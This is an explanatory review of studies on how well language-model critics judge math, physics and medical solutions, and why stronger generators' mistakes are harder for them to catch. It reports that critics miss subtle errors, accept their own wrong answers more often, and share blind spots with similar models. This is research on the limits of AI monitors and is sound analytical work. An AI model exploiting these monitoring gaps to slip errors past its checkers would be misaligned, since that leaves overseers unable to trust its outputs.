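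Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions by general-purpose and mathematical models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found correct answers with faulty reasoning across models and problem sets, even when they generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

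### Newer generators, and stricter or looser readers

Two other studies measured hidden flaws in strong generators, but neither gives a clean comparison with weak ones.

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students with experience in math competitions read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained to reason at length. Of the 117 solutions with a right answer, 59 (about half) had flawed reasoning.

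| Problems | Right answers | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 52 | 24 (46%) |
| OpenMathReasoning (problems from an online forum) | 52 | 22 (42%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 13 (100%) |

(In its introduction, the paper gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but its table shows that 57.7% is the sound share.)

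*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The models reached the right answer 154 times, and 24 of those solutions (16%) contained a false step.

The difference between 50% and 16% in hidden flaws may not be due to better models, because the two studies also covered different subjects and applied different standards. Guo and colleagues rejected any solution with a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues looked for false statements, and did not count a plausible claim as an error merely because its justification was incomplete.

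A solution that tests three values of n and declares a general rule is flawed by the first standard but may pass the second, since the rule is true. The solution that finds x = −5 and then takes the absolute value can pass the first and fail the second. Yeadon and colleagues would count the wrong value as a false step, whereas Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer.

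Even readers with the same instructions often disagree. In the physics study, the human annotators and a separate debate between two models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time. An author settled the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

The share of right answers that have flawed reasoning is also easily confused with the share of flawed solutions that reach a right answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of solutions with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model relied on memorised facts instead of the text, and in others it made a mistake and then corrected it. In the physics study, 24 of the 107 flawed solutions (22%) had a right answer. Both figures are shares of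 flawed solutions, so they don't measure how common hidden flaws are among right answers.

### How hidden flaws distort a critic's score

Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that whether a solution with a right answer but faulty reasoning counts as correct depends on what the label is meant to measure. If labels are based on the final answer, a critic that finds the flaw in such a solution is marked wrong.

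The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let f be the flawed share of a generator's right-answer solutions. Let a be the rate at which the critic accepts the sound ones, and d the rate at which it rejects the flawed ones. (The detection rate D, by contrast, concerns solutions with wrong answers.) Measured with final-answer labels, the acceptance rate is

A = (1 − f) × a + f × (1 − d).

Suppose a critic accepts 97% of sound solutions and rejects 60% of flawed ones. If 30% of a weak generator's right-answer solutions have hidden flaws, the critic's measured acceptance rate on them is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.80. If only 5% of a strong generator's do, the rate is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94. The strong generator's rate is 14 points higher even though the critic accepts sound solutions from both generators at the same rate. Balanced accuracy would rise by 7 points for the same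 reason.

In general, the measured acceptance rates of two generators differ by (a + d − 1) times the difference in their flawed shares. The distortion is therefore greatest for critics that are good at finding hidden flaws. A critic that ignores the reasoning and accepts 95% of right answers scores 95% whatever the flawed share. A perfect judge of reasoning would score 70% on the weak generator above.

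Mang and colleagues published counts that show the effect in real data. They gave a critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reference answer and asked it to look for flaws in 859 solutions in which their two small models had reached the right answer. Human annotators had judged the same solutions. The last column shows what the critic's acceptance rate would have been if the solutions had been labeled by their final answers.

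| Problems | Right-answer solutions | Flawed share | Sound solutions accepted | Acceptance rate by final-answer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% | 82% | 70% |
| AIME | 71 | 41% | 81% | 49% |
| AMC | 236 | 45% | 87% | 48% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 84% | 42% |

The critic accepted about the same share of sound solutions on MATH as on OlympiadBench. But if every solution with a right final answer counted as correct, its acceptance rate for correct solutions would be 28 points lower on OlympiadBench, because many more of the right answers there had faulty reasoning and the critic rejected nearly all of those solutions. The share of flawed solutions differs between benchmarks here, but a difference between generators would have the same effect.

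If critics accept more right-answer solutions from strong generators, the reason may be that these solutions are sounder. That would fit the argument that strong generators are easier to judge, but it would not show that critics make fewer mistakes on their solutions, because some of the weak generators' solutions were correctly rejected.

### How many rejections are justified?

In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), researchers took 90 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that had right answers but in which a 7-billion-parameter critic had flagged a faulty step. They read the first flagged step in each to check whether it was really faulty.

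| What the flagged step contained | Solutions |
|---|---|
| An error that the solution never corrected | 32 (35.6%) |
| An error that the solution corrected later | 8 (8.9%) |
| Correct reasoning | 21 (23.3%) |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 (18.9%) |
| Correct text, badly divided into steps | 12 (13.3%) |

The critic flagged errors in 90 solutions that had correct final answers. Final-answer labels count all 90 flags as mistakes, but 40 of them (44%) pointed to genuine errors. For example, one problem involved two circles that intersect at the origin and one other point. The generator stated that the origin was not an intersection, but still found the right slope for the line through both intersections.

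The other 50 flags were false alarms, and 29 of them had little to do with mathematical reasoning. The critic judged each step separately, so an introductory sentence such as "let's break it down" could count as a faulty step. In one case, two equations had run together and looked like a single false one.

The share of flags that are justified depends on the critic as well as the generator. In the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the critic flagged 388 solutions with right answers, and human annotators agreed that 295 of them (76%) were flawed. That critic was much stronger, and its instructions described the six kinds of flaw to look for.

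Knowing the right answer does not seem to help a critic find hidden flaws. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight critics the physics solutions with and without a reference answer described as correct. With it, the critics flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. For solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). The critics had been explicitly warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

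## Does a critic's accuracy change with the strength of the generator?

Yes, as generators get stronger, critics accept a slightly larger share of their correct solutions but also miss a much larger share of their wrong ones. The main evidence is a 2025 experiment in which 15 models judged one another's solutions. The results of a smaller study of olympiad proofs are partly consistent with it.

### Two benchmarks called CriticBench

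Two earlier studies had similar results, and both named their benchmark CriticBench. In 2023, Luo and colleagues had PaLM 2 models of five sizes judge one another's answers to arithmetic, coding and factual questions. The larger critics were generally good at judging answers from smaller models, probably because smaller models make more obvious errors. The researchers picked one right and one wrong answer per question from each generator, so their accuracy figures should be close to balanced accuracy. They also favoured convincing wrong answers, which probably made the generators look more alike than they are.

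However, this result comes from very few critics. PaLM 2 models of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing, and even the largest was only 54% accurate on the coding questions. The generators also came from the same family as the critics. The strongest generator was the same model as the largest critic, so any difficulty that critic had in judging strong generators could have been difficulty in judging its own mistakes.

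The other *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of models. Eight generators from the LLaMA 2, Vicuna and GPT families answered questions from 15 datasets, and 17 models judged the answers. Critics again did better at judging answers from weak generators.

But the score used in this study, F1, favours weak generators. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of rejected answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. The first share depends on how many of the answers are wrong. In this study, the small model Vicuna-7B answered 32% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 74%. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its F1 would be about 80% on Vicuna-7B and about 70% on GPT-4, so the weaker generator would look easier to judge.

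### Fifteen models judge one another

Zhou and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid most of these problems. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both generator and critic, which gives 225 pairings. The test set drew on 12 benchmarks and consisted of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. The paper was posted in September 2025 and appeared as a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

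The procedure had four steps:

1. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers kept eight of its attempts, balanced between right and wrong where possible.
2. Every critic judged the kept attempts of all 15 generators.
3. To compare acceptance rates, the researchers used only problems that every generator had solved at least once. To compare detection rates, they used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.
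4. They drew one suitable solution per problem from each generator at random, calculated the rates, repeated this eight times and took the average.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same problems and the same number of solutions for every generator. Without this matching, the comparison would be unfair to strong generators, as it would be with hidden flaws, because more of their correct solutions are to hard problems and critics are less likely to accept a correct solution when the problem is hard.

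### Acceptance rose slightly and detection fell sharply

On the matched problems, most acceptance rates for correct solutions were above 0.7, and they rose toward 1.0 as the generators got stronger. This agrees with the claim that correct solutions from strong generators are easier to accept, but the effect is mild because critics already accepted most correct solutions from weak generators. Hidden flaws in the solutions may explain some of the effect, since the labels depend only on the final answer.

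Detection of wrong solutions changed much more. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that detection fell as generators got stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly all critics.

For this critic, the gain in acceptance cannot make up for the loss in detection. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy on that generator would be (100 + 17) / 2 = 58.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, an acceptance rate of 70% would give (70 + 68) / 2 = 69%. Its balanced accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B would drop to 58.5% only if it accepted just 49% of that generator's correct solutions, and very few pairings in the experiment had a rate that low.

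The researchers also checked whether the pattern depended on the kind of critic or on its instructions:

- **Reasoning critics.** Versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length before giving a verdict showed the same pattern. Their detection rates also fell as generators got stronger, although apparently not as far as those of the ordinary critics.
- **A larger critic.** Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, was also worse at catching the mistakes of stronger generators in mathematics.
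- **Other instructions.** Qwen2.5-72B judged the mathematics solutions again under two other prompts. One told it to solve the problem before judging the solution, and the other told it to act as a mathematics teacher and grade step by step. Detection fell with the generator's strength under both.

So longer reasoning may reduce the effect, but it does not remove it.

### Harder problems mainly lower acceptance

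Problem difficulty had a different effect. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the generators' average success rate on it, and divided the problems into four equal groups. The critics accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier. Error detection rates showed no consistent trend, except that the reasoning critics caught more errors on easier problems.

Critics often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On a hard problem their own answer is more likely to be wrong, and when it is, they reject a correct solution. In one such problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

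After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 2/6 = 1/3. A small generator, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right. GPT-4o, as the critic, also counted six balls and two that would work. But it then accepted only one particular ball, gave the probability as 1/5, and rejected the solution.

To see how common this was, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct solutions that GPT-4o had judged at each level of difficulty and had another model examine GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, and the proportion was lower on easier problems. This cause is important but doesn't explain most of the false rejections on hard problems.

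A critic that judges solutions by comparing them with its own answer can do worse than guessing. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct solution. When the generator is also wrong, and each picks one of the two wrong options at random, they agree half the time, so the critic rejects only half of the wrong solutions. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy fell below 50% on the hardest of the ordinary-language reasoning questions, some of which have three options.

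### Proofs by frontier models

The generators in that experiment were well behind the best models even in 2025. *Hard2Verify*, published in October 2025 by Pandit and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tested critics on stronger ones. The team gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions, most of them proofs. 52 annotators labelled all 1,860 steps, judging 1,080 correct and 780 wrong. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, not counting several rounds of review.

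The same three models then served as critics. Over all the solutions together, they judged steps as follows:

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, and its errors were the easiest for all three critics to catch. This matches Zhou and colleagues' result, but with much more capable models and with expert labels instead of final-answer labels.

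GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even when GPT-5 was the critic. Critics also did not always accept more of the correct steps from a stronger generator. As a critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

With only three generators, one model's tendency to make obvious errors could be mistaken for an effect of generator strength.

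The three generators did not fail on the same problems. Claude Sonnet 4 made at least one error in 68 of its 72 solutions, while the published rates imply that the other two models together made errors in 90 of 128. Claude Sonnet 4's errors therefore include more mistakes on problems that the other models could solve, and those mistakes may be easier to find.

The other reason is the labelling rule, which counts any step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong. Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of noticing the problem at each wrong step, and once it has noticed, it rejects every later step too. If a solution has two wrong steps in a row, the critic rejects 41% of the wrong steps on average. If it has six, the critic rejects 66%, although it is no better at spotting any one mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and had the largest share of wrong ones, so the rule could have made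 its errors look easier to catch.

### One critic's fall from 78.3 to 37.3

*Hard2Verify* also showed that a critic can do much worse outside the conditions of earlier tests. In finding the first wrong step, the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Each score is the harmonic mean of the critic's success rates on correct and wrong solutions.

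It would be easy to blame the stronger generators, but almost everything else changed too:

| | *ProcessBench* | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | Three leading models of 2025 |
| Problems | School arithmetic to olympiads | Olympiads from 2024 and 2025 |
| Share without a short, checkable answer | 10.3% | 78.5% |

The annotators of *Hard2Verify* gave no credit for a step that cited a theorem without showing that the theorem applied. Many of its problems were also too recent for some critics to have seen the answers in training.

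The score of 37.3 is the harmonic mean of two rates. The reward model accepted 56% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 28% of the wrong ones. On *ProcessBench*, it must have accepted at least 64% of correct solutions on average, since a lower rate could not produce a harmonic mean of 78.3. Acceptance therefore seems to have fallen, and harder problems may be the cause, since stronger generators should have raised it, according to the results of Zhou and colleagues. However, the benchmark behind the score of 37.3 contains only 42 fully correct solutions, so a fall from 64% to 56% could be chance.

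Much of the difficulty was also in locating errors rather than noticing them. When judging whole solutions, the same reward model rejected 78% of the wrong ones. Its score of 37.3 is therefore poor evidence that stronger generators make a critic's verdicts less accurate.

### What matching the problems does and does not remove

The case that generator strength affects detection depends mostly on the matched comparison, which uses errors from every generator on the same problems. The strong generators' errors therefore cannot be harder to catch just because they come from harder problems. Requiring an error from every generator doesn't leave only very hard problems, because a generator that solves a problem 95% of the time still has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 64 attempts.

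Zhou and colleagues also compared generators on 181 mathematics problems of similar difficulty, which the generators solved in 70% to 80% of attempts on average. With GPT-4o as the critic, detection again fell sharply as generators got stronger, and acceptance rose modestly. The same happened with the other two kinds of question.

But the acceptance and detection rates in the matched comparison come from different sets of problems. The acceptance set includes only problems that every generator solved, even Gemma2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. The detection set includes only problems that every generator, even the strongest, failed at least once. The acceptance set therefore leans towards easier problems and the detection set towards harder ones. Because acceptance depends on difficulty, averaging the two rates does not give the balanced accuracy for any one set of problems.

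One further result suggests that this matters. The researchers measured balanced accuracy for three generators from the Gemma 2 family, on problems of similar difficulty but without matching individual problems. With Qwen3-32B as the critic, the generator with the highest balanced accuracy was different in each band:

| Average share of attempts that succeeded | Generator whose solutions the critic judged best |
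|---|---|
| 90–100% | Gemma2-2B |
| 70–80% | Gemma2-9B |
| 30–40% | Gemma2-27B |

The pattern was similar with GPT-4o. So on hard problems, the strongest of these generators was the easiest to judge. One possible reason is that a very small model gets few hard problems right, and those right answers are the most likely to contain hidden flaws. If so, a generator's growing ability to hide mistakes becomes the main effect on the critic's accuracy only once the generator is strong enough to reason soundly about the problem.

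This comparison gives no evidence about the strongest models, and the researchers used it to choose generators, not to test the effect of strength. But it means that on at least one kind of problem, balanced accuracy does not fall with every increase in generator strength.

### Wrong reference answers

Matching also leaves errors in the labels. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct solution is labeled "wrong", and a critic that accepts it appears to have missed a mistake. This affects strong generators more, because they make fewer real mistakes and find the true answer more often.

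Let m be the share of a generator's labelled errors that are in fact right. Let d be the rate at which the critic rejects genuine errors, and let a be the rate at which it accepts solutions that are really right. Then

measured detection = (1 − m) × d + m × (1 − a).

Suppose d is 0.7 and a is 0.97 for every generator. If m is 0.02 for a weak generator, measured detection is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.69. If m is 0.30 for a strong generator, measured detection is 0.70 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.50. The strong generator's errors look much harder to catch, although the critic catches the same share of each generator's errors.

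A few wrong reference answers are enough to produce such a difference. In the invented example below, 20 out of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and neither generator ever gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems it really solves | 40% | 95% |
| Errors on problems with a sound reference answer | 588 | 49 |
| Labelled errors on problems with a wrong reference answer | 20 | 20 |
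| Right answers among those 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Share of all labelled errors that are right (m) | 1.3% | 27.5% |
| Measured detection | 69% | 52% |

Matching reduces this distortion but does not remove it. All 20 problems with a wrong reference answer stay in the detection set, because both generators seem to fail on them. If 180 other problems stay in, each generator contributes 200 labelled errors, one per problem. About 19 of the strong generator's labelled errors are actually correct solutions, compared with about 8 of the weak generator's. Measured detection would be 64% for the strong generator and 67% for the weak one, so the false gap shrinks from about 18 points to about 4.

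Wrong labels may explain some of the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, but not most of it. To explain all of it, at least 75% of Qwen3-32B's apparent errors would have to be correct answers, even if the critic never rejected a correct answer (0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17). The checks for equivalent answers would not catch a wrong reference answer, but it is very unlikely that three-quarters of the matched problems have one.

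Some labels are also open to dispute. One question states that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, then asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The reference answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the text rules out a mammal being a reptile. A critic rejected this answer and said it should have been "no", which is what most people would say. A strong generator that answered "no" would be labeled wrong, and a critic that agreed would seem to have missed an error.

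### Critics and generators that resemble each other

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so the low detection rate of 0.17 might reflect their similarity as well as the generator's strength. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes, and a critic that would make the same mistake is unlikely to detect it.

Lu and colleagues tested 21 models trained to follow instructions. Critics that were better at solving problems themselves accepted wrong solutions more often when these came from models in their own family, and slightly less often when they came from other families. Keeping only the solutions a critic accepted improved accuracy less when the generator's solutions tended to resemble the critic's own.

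The effect is clearest when a model judges its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without knowing which model had written them. The odds of a critic accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how easily each generator's errors were accepted. A critic that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

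But similarity cannot explain the whole pattern. GPT-4o was the only model of its family in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and its detection rate also fell sharply with stronger generators. Critics from all the other families showed the same trend. The figure of 0.17 may well exaggerate the effect of strength alone. Separating strength from similarity across all 225 pairings, as *Verification Mirage* did for its 36, would give a better estimate.

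### Critics in 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison with the leading models of 2026. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, testing newer critics on 888 model-written proofs. The problems come from undergraduate courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a contest for college students. Experts read each proof in full and rejected it only for a fatal error, meaning one that invalidates the argument. Slips that a small correction would fix did not count.

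The last column below counts a rejection only if the critic's explanation also agreed well enough with the experts' analysis.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
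| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Even recent critics miss many errors in proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the better models at writing proofs, but as a critic it approved 62% of invalid proofs. The critics that caught more errors also rejected more valid proofs, sometimes because they penalised minor slips.

These rates are probably worse than they would be on an ordinary sample of proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed the proofs that were trivial to judge. They had another model judge each proof several times and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied.

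One critic, gpt-oss-120b, appears in both proof benchmarks. In *Hard2Verify* it accepted 88% of correct solutions and rejected 80% of wrong ones. In the newer *AdvancedMathBench* it accepted 95% of correct solutions but rejected only 39% of wrong ones. Stronger generators in *AdvancedMathBench* could explain both changes, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. *AdvancedMathBench* removed proofs that were easy to judge. *Hard2Verify* had the critic judge every step and counted a solution as rejected if the critic rejected any step, which makes rejection more likely.

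Kong and colleagues report each critic's rates for all the proofs together, not separately for each generator. Since experts have already labelled the proofs, it would take little work to split the same verdicts by generator and test whether the effect holds for newer models.

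## Why are stronger models' mistakes harder to catch?

The best-supported explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes that a critic can see without doing the mathematics itself. Shared blind spots also make mistakes harder to catch when the critic and the generator are similar models. A strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on harder problems, but in the one experiment that controlled for difficulty, this explained little of the drop in detection.

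### Fewer flaws to find

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that larger models had "harder-to-critique outputs". They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Larger models were still generally better at critiquing their own summaries.

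An answer can be hard to critique because its flaws are subtle, or because it has few or none. Better answers have fewer flaws, so a critic can make fewer valid objections even if each flaw is just as easy to spot. Saunders and colleagues made their models critique every summary, including perfect ones, which have no flaws to find.

Detection rates avoid part of this difficulty because they cover only wrong solutions, which all contain at least one mistake. But a weak model's wrong solution may contain several. Suppose a critic has a 25% chance of noticing each mistake, independently of the others, and rejects a solution if it notices any. It would reject 25% of solutions with one mistake and 68% of solutions with four. So a strong model's wrong solutions could be harder to catch just because they contain fewer mistakes.

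### Counting surface errors

Zhou and colleagues also looked at what kind of mistakes the generators made. They had GPT-4.1-mini read 98,782 wrong solutions, the same ones they had used to measure detection, and look for three kinds of surface error:

- a self-contradiction;
- a basic mistake in arithmetic, algebra or elementary facts, such as misidentifying a prime number;
- a missing final answer, unless the solution had simply run into the length limit.

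For each problem, they drew one wrong solution from each generator and calculated the share that contained a surface error. This share fell clearly as the generators got stronger. The result agrees with an earlier study they cite, in which stronger models' errors shifted from basic miscalculations to more sophisticated reasoning errors.

One of their cases shows the difference. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (probability 1/36) or both pick an odd prime (25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

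The weaker generator, Llama-3.1-8B, listed both of these cases and the mixed case, which it correctly described as giving an odd sum. It then added all three probabilities, got 1, and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction, dropped the mixed case and got 13/18.

The stronger generator, GPT-4o, overlooked the case in which both pick 2. It claimed that both numbers must be odd and correctly calculated 25/36 from there. The rest of the solution is consistent with that mistake. The same critic accepted the solution and repeated the false claim in its explanation.

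Zhou and colleagues point out that the critic had already solved this problem when judging the weaker solution. That makes its failure on GPT-4o's solution look a little worse than it was. Llama-3.1-8B's solution listed every case with its probability, so the critic only had to remove one. To catch GPT-4o's mistake, the critic had to identify a case that the solution never mentioned.

The count relies on GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that may overlook contradictions in well-organised solutions for the same reasons that critics do. If so, some of the apparent fall in surface errors comes from GPT-4.1-mini missing a larger share of them. The count also uses a broad category of basic mistakes, which includes faulty algebra and wrong counting that a critic may find only by redoing the step.

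### How much a visible mistake can help

Suppose a critic can't do the mathematics and sees only one feature of a solution, such as whether it contradicts itself. Let w be the share of wrong solutions with this feature and r the share of right ones, with w at least as large as r. If the critic rejects every solution that has the feature, its detection rate is w and its acceptance rate is 1 − r. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

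(w + 1 − r) / 2 = (1 + D) / 2, where D = w − r.

No other rule lets this critic do better than (1 + D) / 2. Ignoring the feature gives 50%, rejecting the solutions without it gives (1 − D) / 2, and choosing between rules at random gives a result between theirs.

The figures below are invented.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions with a visible contradiction | 50% | 10% |
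| Right solutions with a visible contradiction | 5% | 2% |
| Critic's acceptance rate | 95% | 98% |
| Critic's detection rate | 50% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 54% |

The critic follows the same rule for both generators. With the stronger generator, its acceptance rate rises by 3 points and its detection rate falls by 40 points. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in real critics, and a loss of visible mistakes is enough to produce it.

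A critic can check for more than one kind of mistake. If it could detect three unrelated features, each present in 10% of the strong generator's wrong solutions and 2% of its right ones, the limit would rise from 54% to about 61%.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, points to a general form of this limit that applies to any critic with two possible verdicts, known in statistics as Le Cam's method. It replaces D with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in frequency between wrong and right solutions for any feature, however complicated. In the primes problem, every wrong solution and no right one has the feature "the final answer is something other than 13/18", so the distance is 1 and the limit is 100%. But a critic can use this feature only if it knows that the answer is 13/18, so once the visible mistakes are gone, it has to do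 the mathematics itself.

D can't be calculated for real generators from the published count, because Zhou and colleagues counted surface errors only in wrong solutions. Solutions with right answers can also contain contradictions, which are hidden flaws, and weak generators may well produce more of them. If so, a contradiction in a weak generator's solution is a less useful sign that the answer is wrong than the count suggests.

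Suppose Qwen2.5-72B rejects 90% of wrong solutions that have a surface error and 10% of those that don't. For its detection rate to fall from 68% on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to 17% on Qwen3-32B's, the share of wrong solutions with surface errors would have to fall from about 73% to about 9%.

### Blind spots that two models share

A critic may also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. Lu and colleagues studied this using 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine datasets, including mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, science and commonsense questions. They compared how models judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families.

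For the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, verifier gain was negligible when a model judged its own solutions, somewhat larger when it judged solutions from other models in its family, and largest when it judged solutions from other families. The training that made the basic Qwen models better at solving problems also made them accept more of their own wrong answers, but it made them more useful as critics of other families' solutions.

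To measure resemblance directly, the researchers converted each solution from 12 of the models into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They then calculated how similar two models' embeddings were, averaged over all the problems. The more similar the critic and generator were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the critic accepted, both within families and across them. Verifier gain also fell clearly with similarity across families, but within families it was too small to show a clear trend.

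The apparent effect of similarity between models could be an effect of their strength. Strong models write mostly correct solutions, and correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike. Verifier gain is also smaller for strong generators because they have less room for improvement.

A second measure partly deals with this. The researchers calculated how predictable each generator's text was to each critic, then subtracted the generator's average over all critics. This compares different critics on the same generator, which largely removes the effect of the generator's strength. Critics for which the text was more predictable still accepted more wrong answers, and across families they still produced smaller gains. However, the adjustment does not remove differences in the critics' own strength and leniency.

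### Judging fixed wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* is a cleaner test of whether models are especially likely to overlook their own mistakes, because all six of its critics judged the same 20,394 wrong answers to medical image questions from five datasets.

The table gives each critic's adjusted odds ratio for accepting its own wrong answers. The last two columns come from a smaller follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and show how many percentage points more often the critic accepted its own answers than other models'.

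| Critic | Odds ratio, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

All six models favoured their own answers, whether wrong or right. On average, this preference raised acceptance by 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 points for right ones. The 7.1-point difference (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) is specific to mistakes and comes mostly from three of the models.

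A critic that solves the problem again and compares answers will tend to accept whatever it would have written, right or wrong, so a general preference for its own answers need not be favouritism. The researchers leave the mechanism open and mention answer style as another possible cause.

The mistakes were stable. In a separate test, the models answered questions they had previously got wrong, without seeing their earlier answer. Of 1,503 such attempts, 8% were right and 76% repeated the earlier mistake or gave a compatible answer. The other 16% were wrong in a different way or unclear. So most of these errors did not depend on the critic being swayed by a written answer.

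The models could still catch some of the errors. The researchers designed a procedure in which the model answers the question from scratch, identifies a visual detail that would decide between the two answers, and then looks for that detail without seeing either answer. This made the critics much stricter and somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the five datasets, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 73% to 40%, and balanced accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%. Those figures imply that acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 84% to 62%.

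These models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they got most of the questions wrong. The study is also about who wrote the answer, and provides little evidence about the effect of the writer's strength. Shared blind spots explain why a critic is bad at judging answers from generators that resemble it, but they explain the effect of strength only if stronger generators share more blind spots with critics in general.

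### Mistakes that survive one check tend to survive the next

Stronger models' mistakes could be harder to catch if the models catch the easy ones themselves before a critic sees them. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, mathematically models what happens to the remaining mistakes in a system that returns an answer only if several checks in a row accept it.

In this model, each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a check, and these probabilities range from near zero to near one. The first check removes mostly the wrong answers that are easy to catch, so the ones that reach the second check are harder to catch on average.

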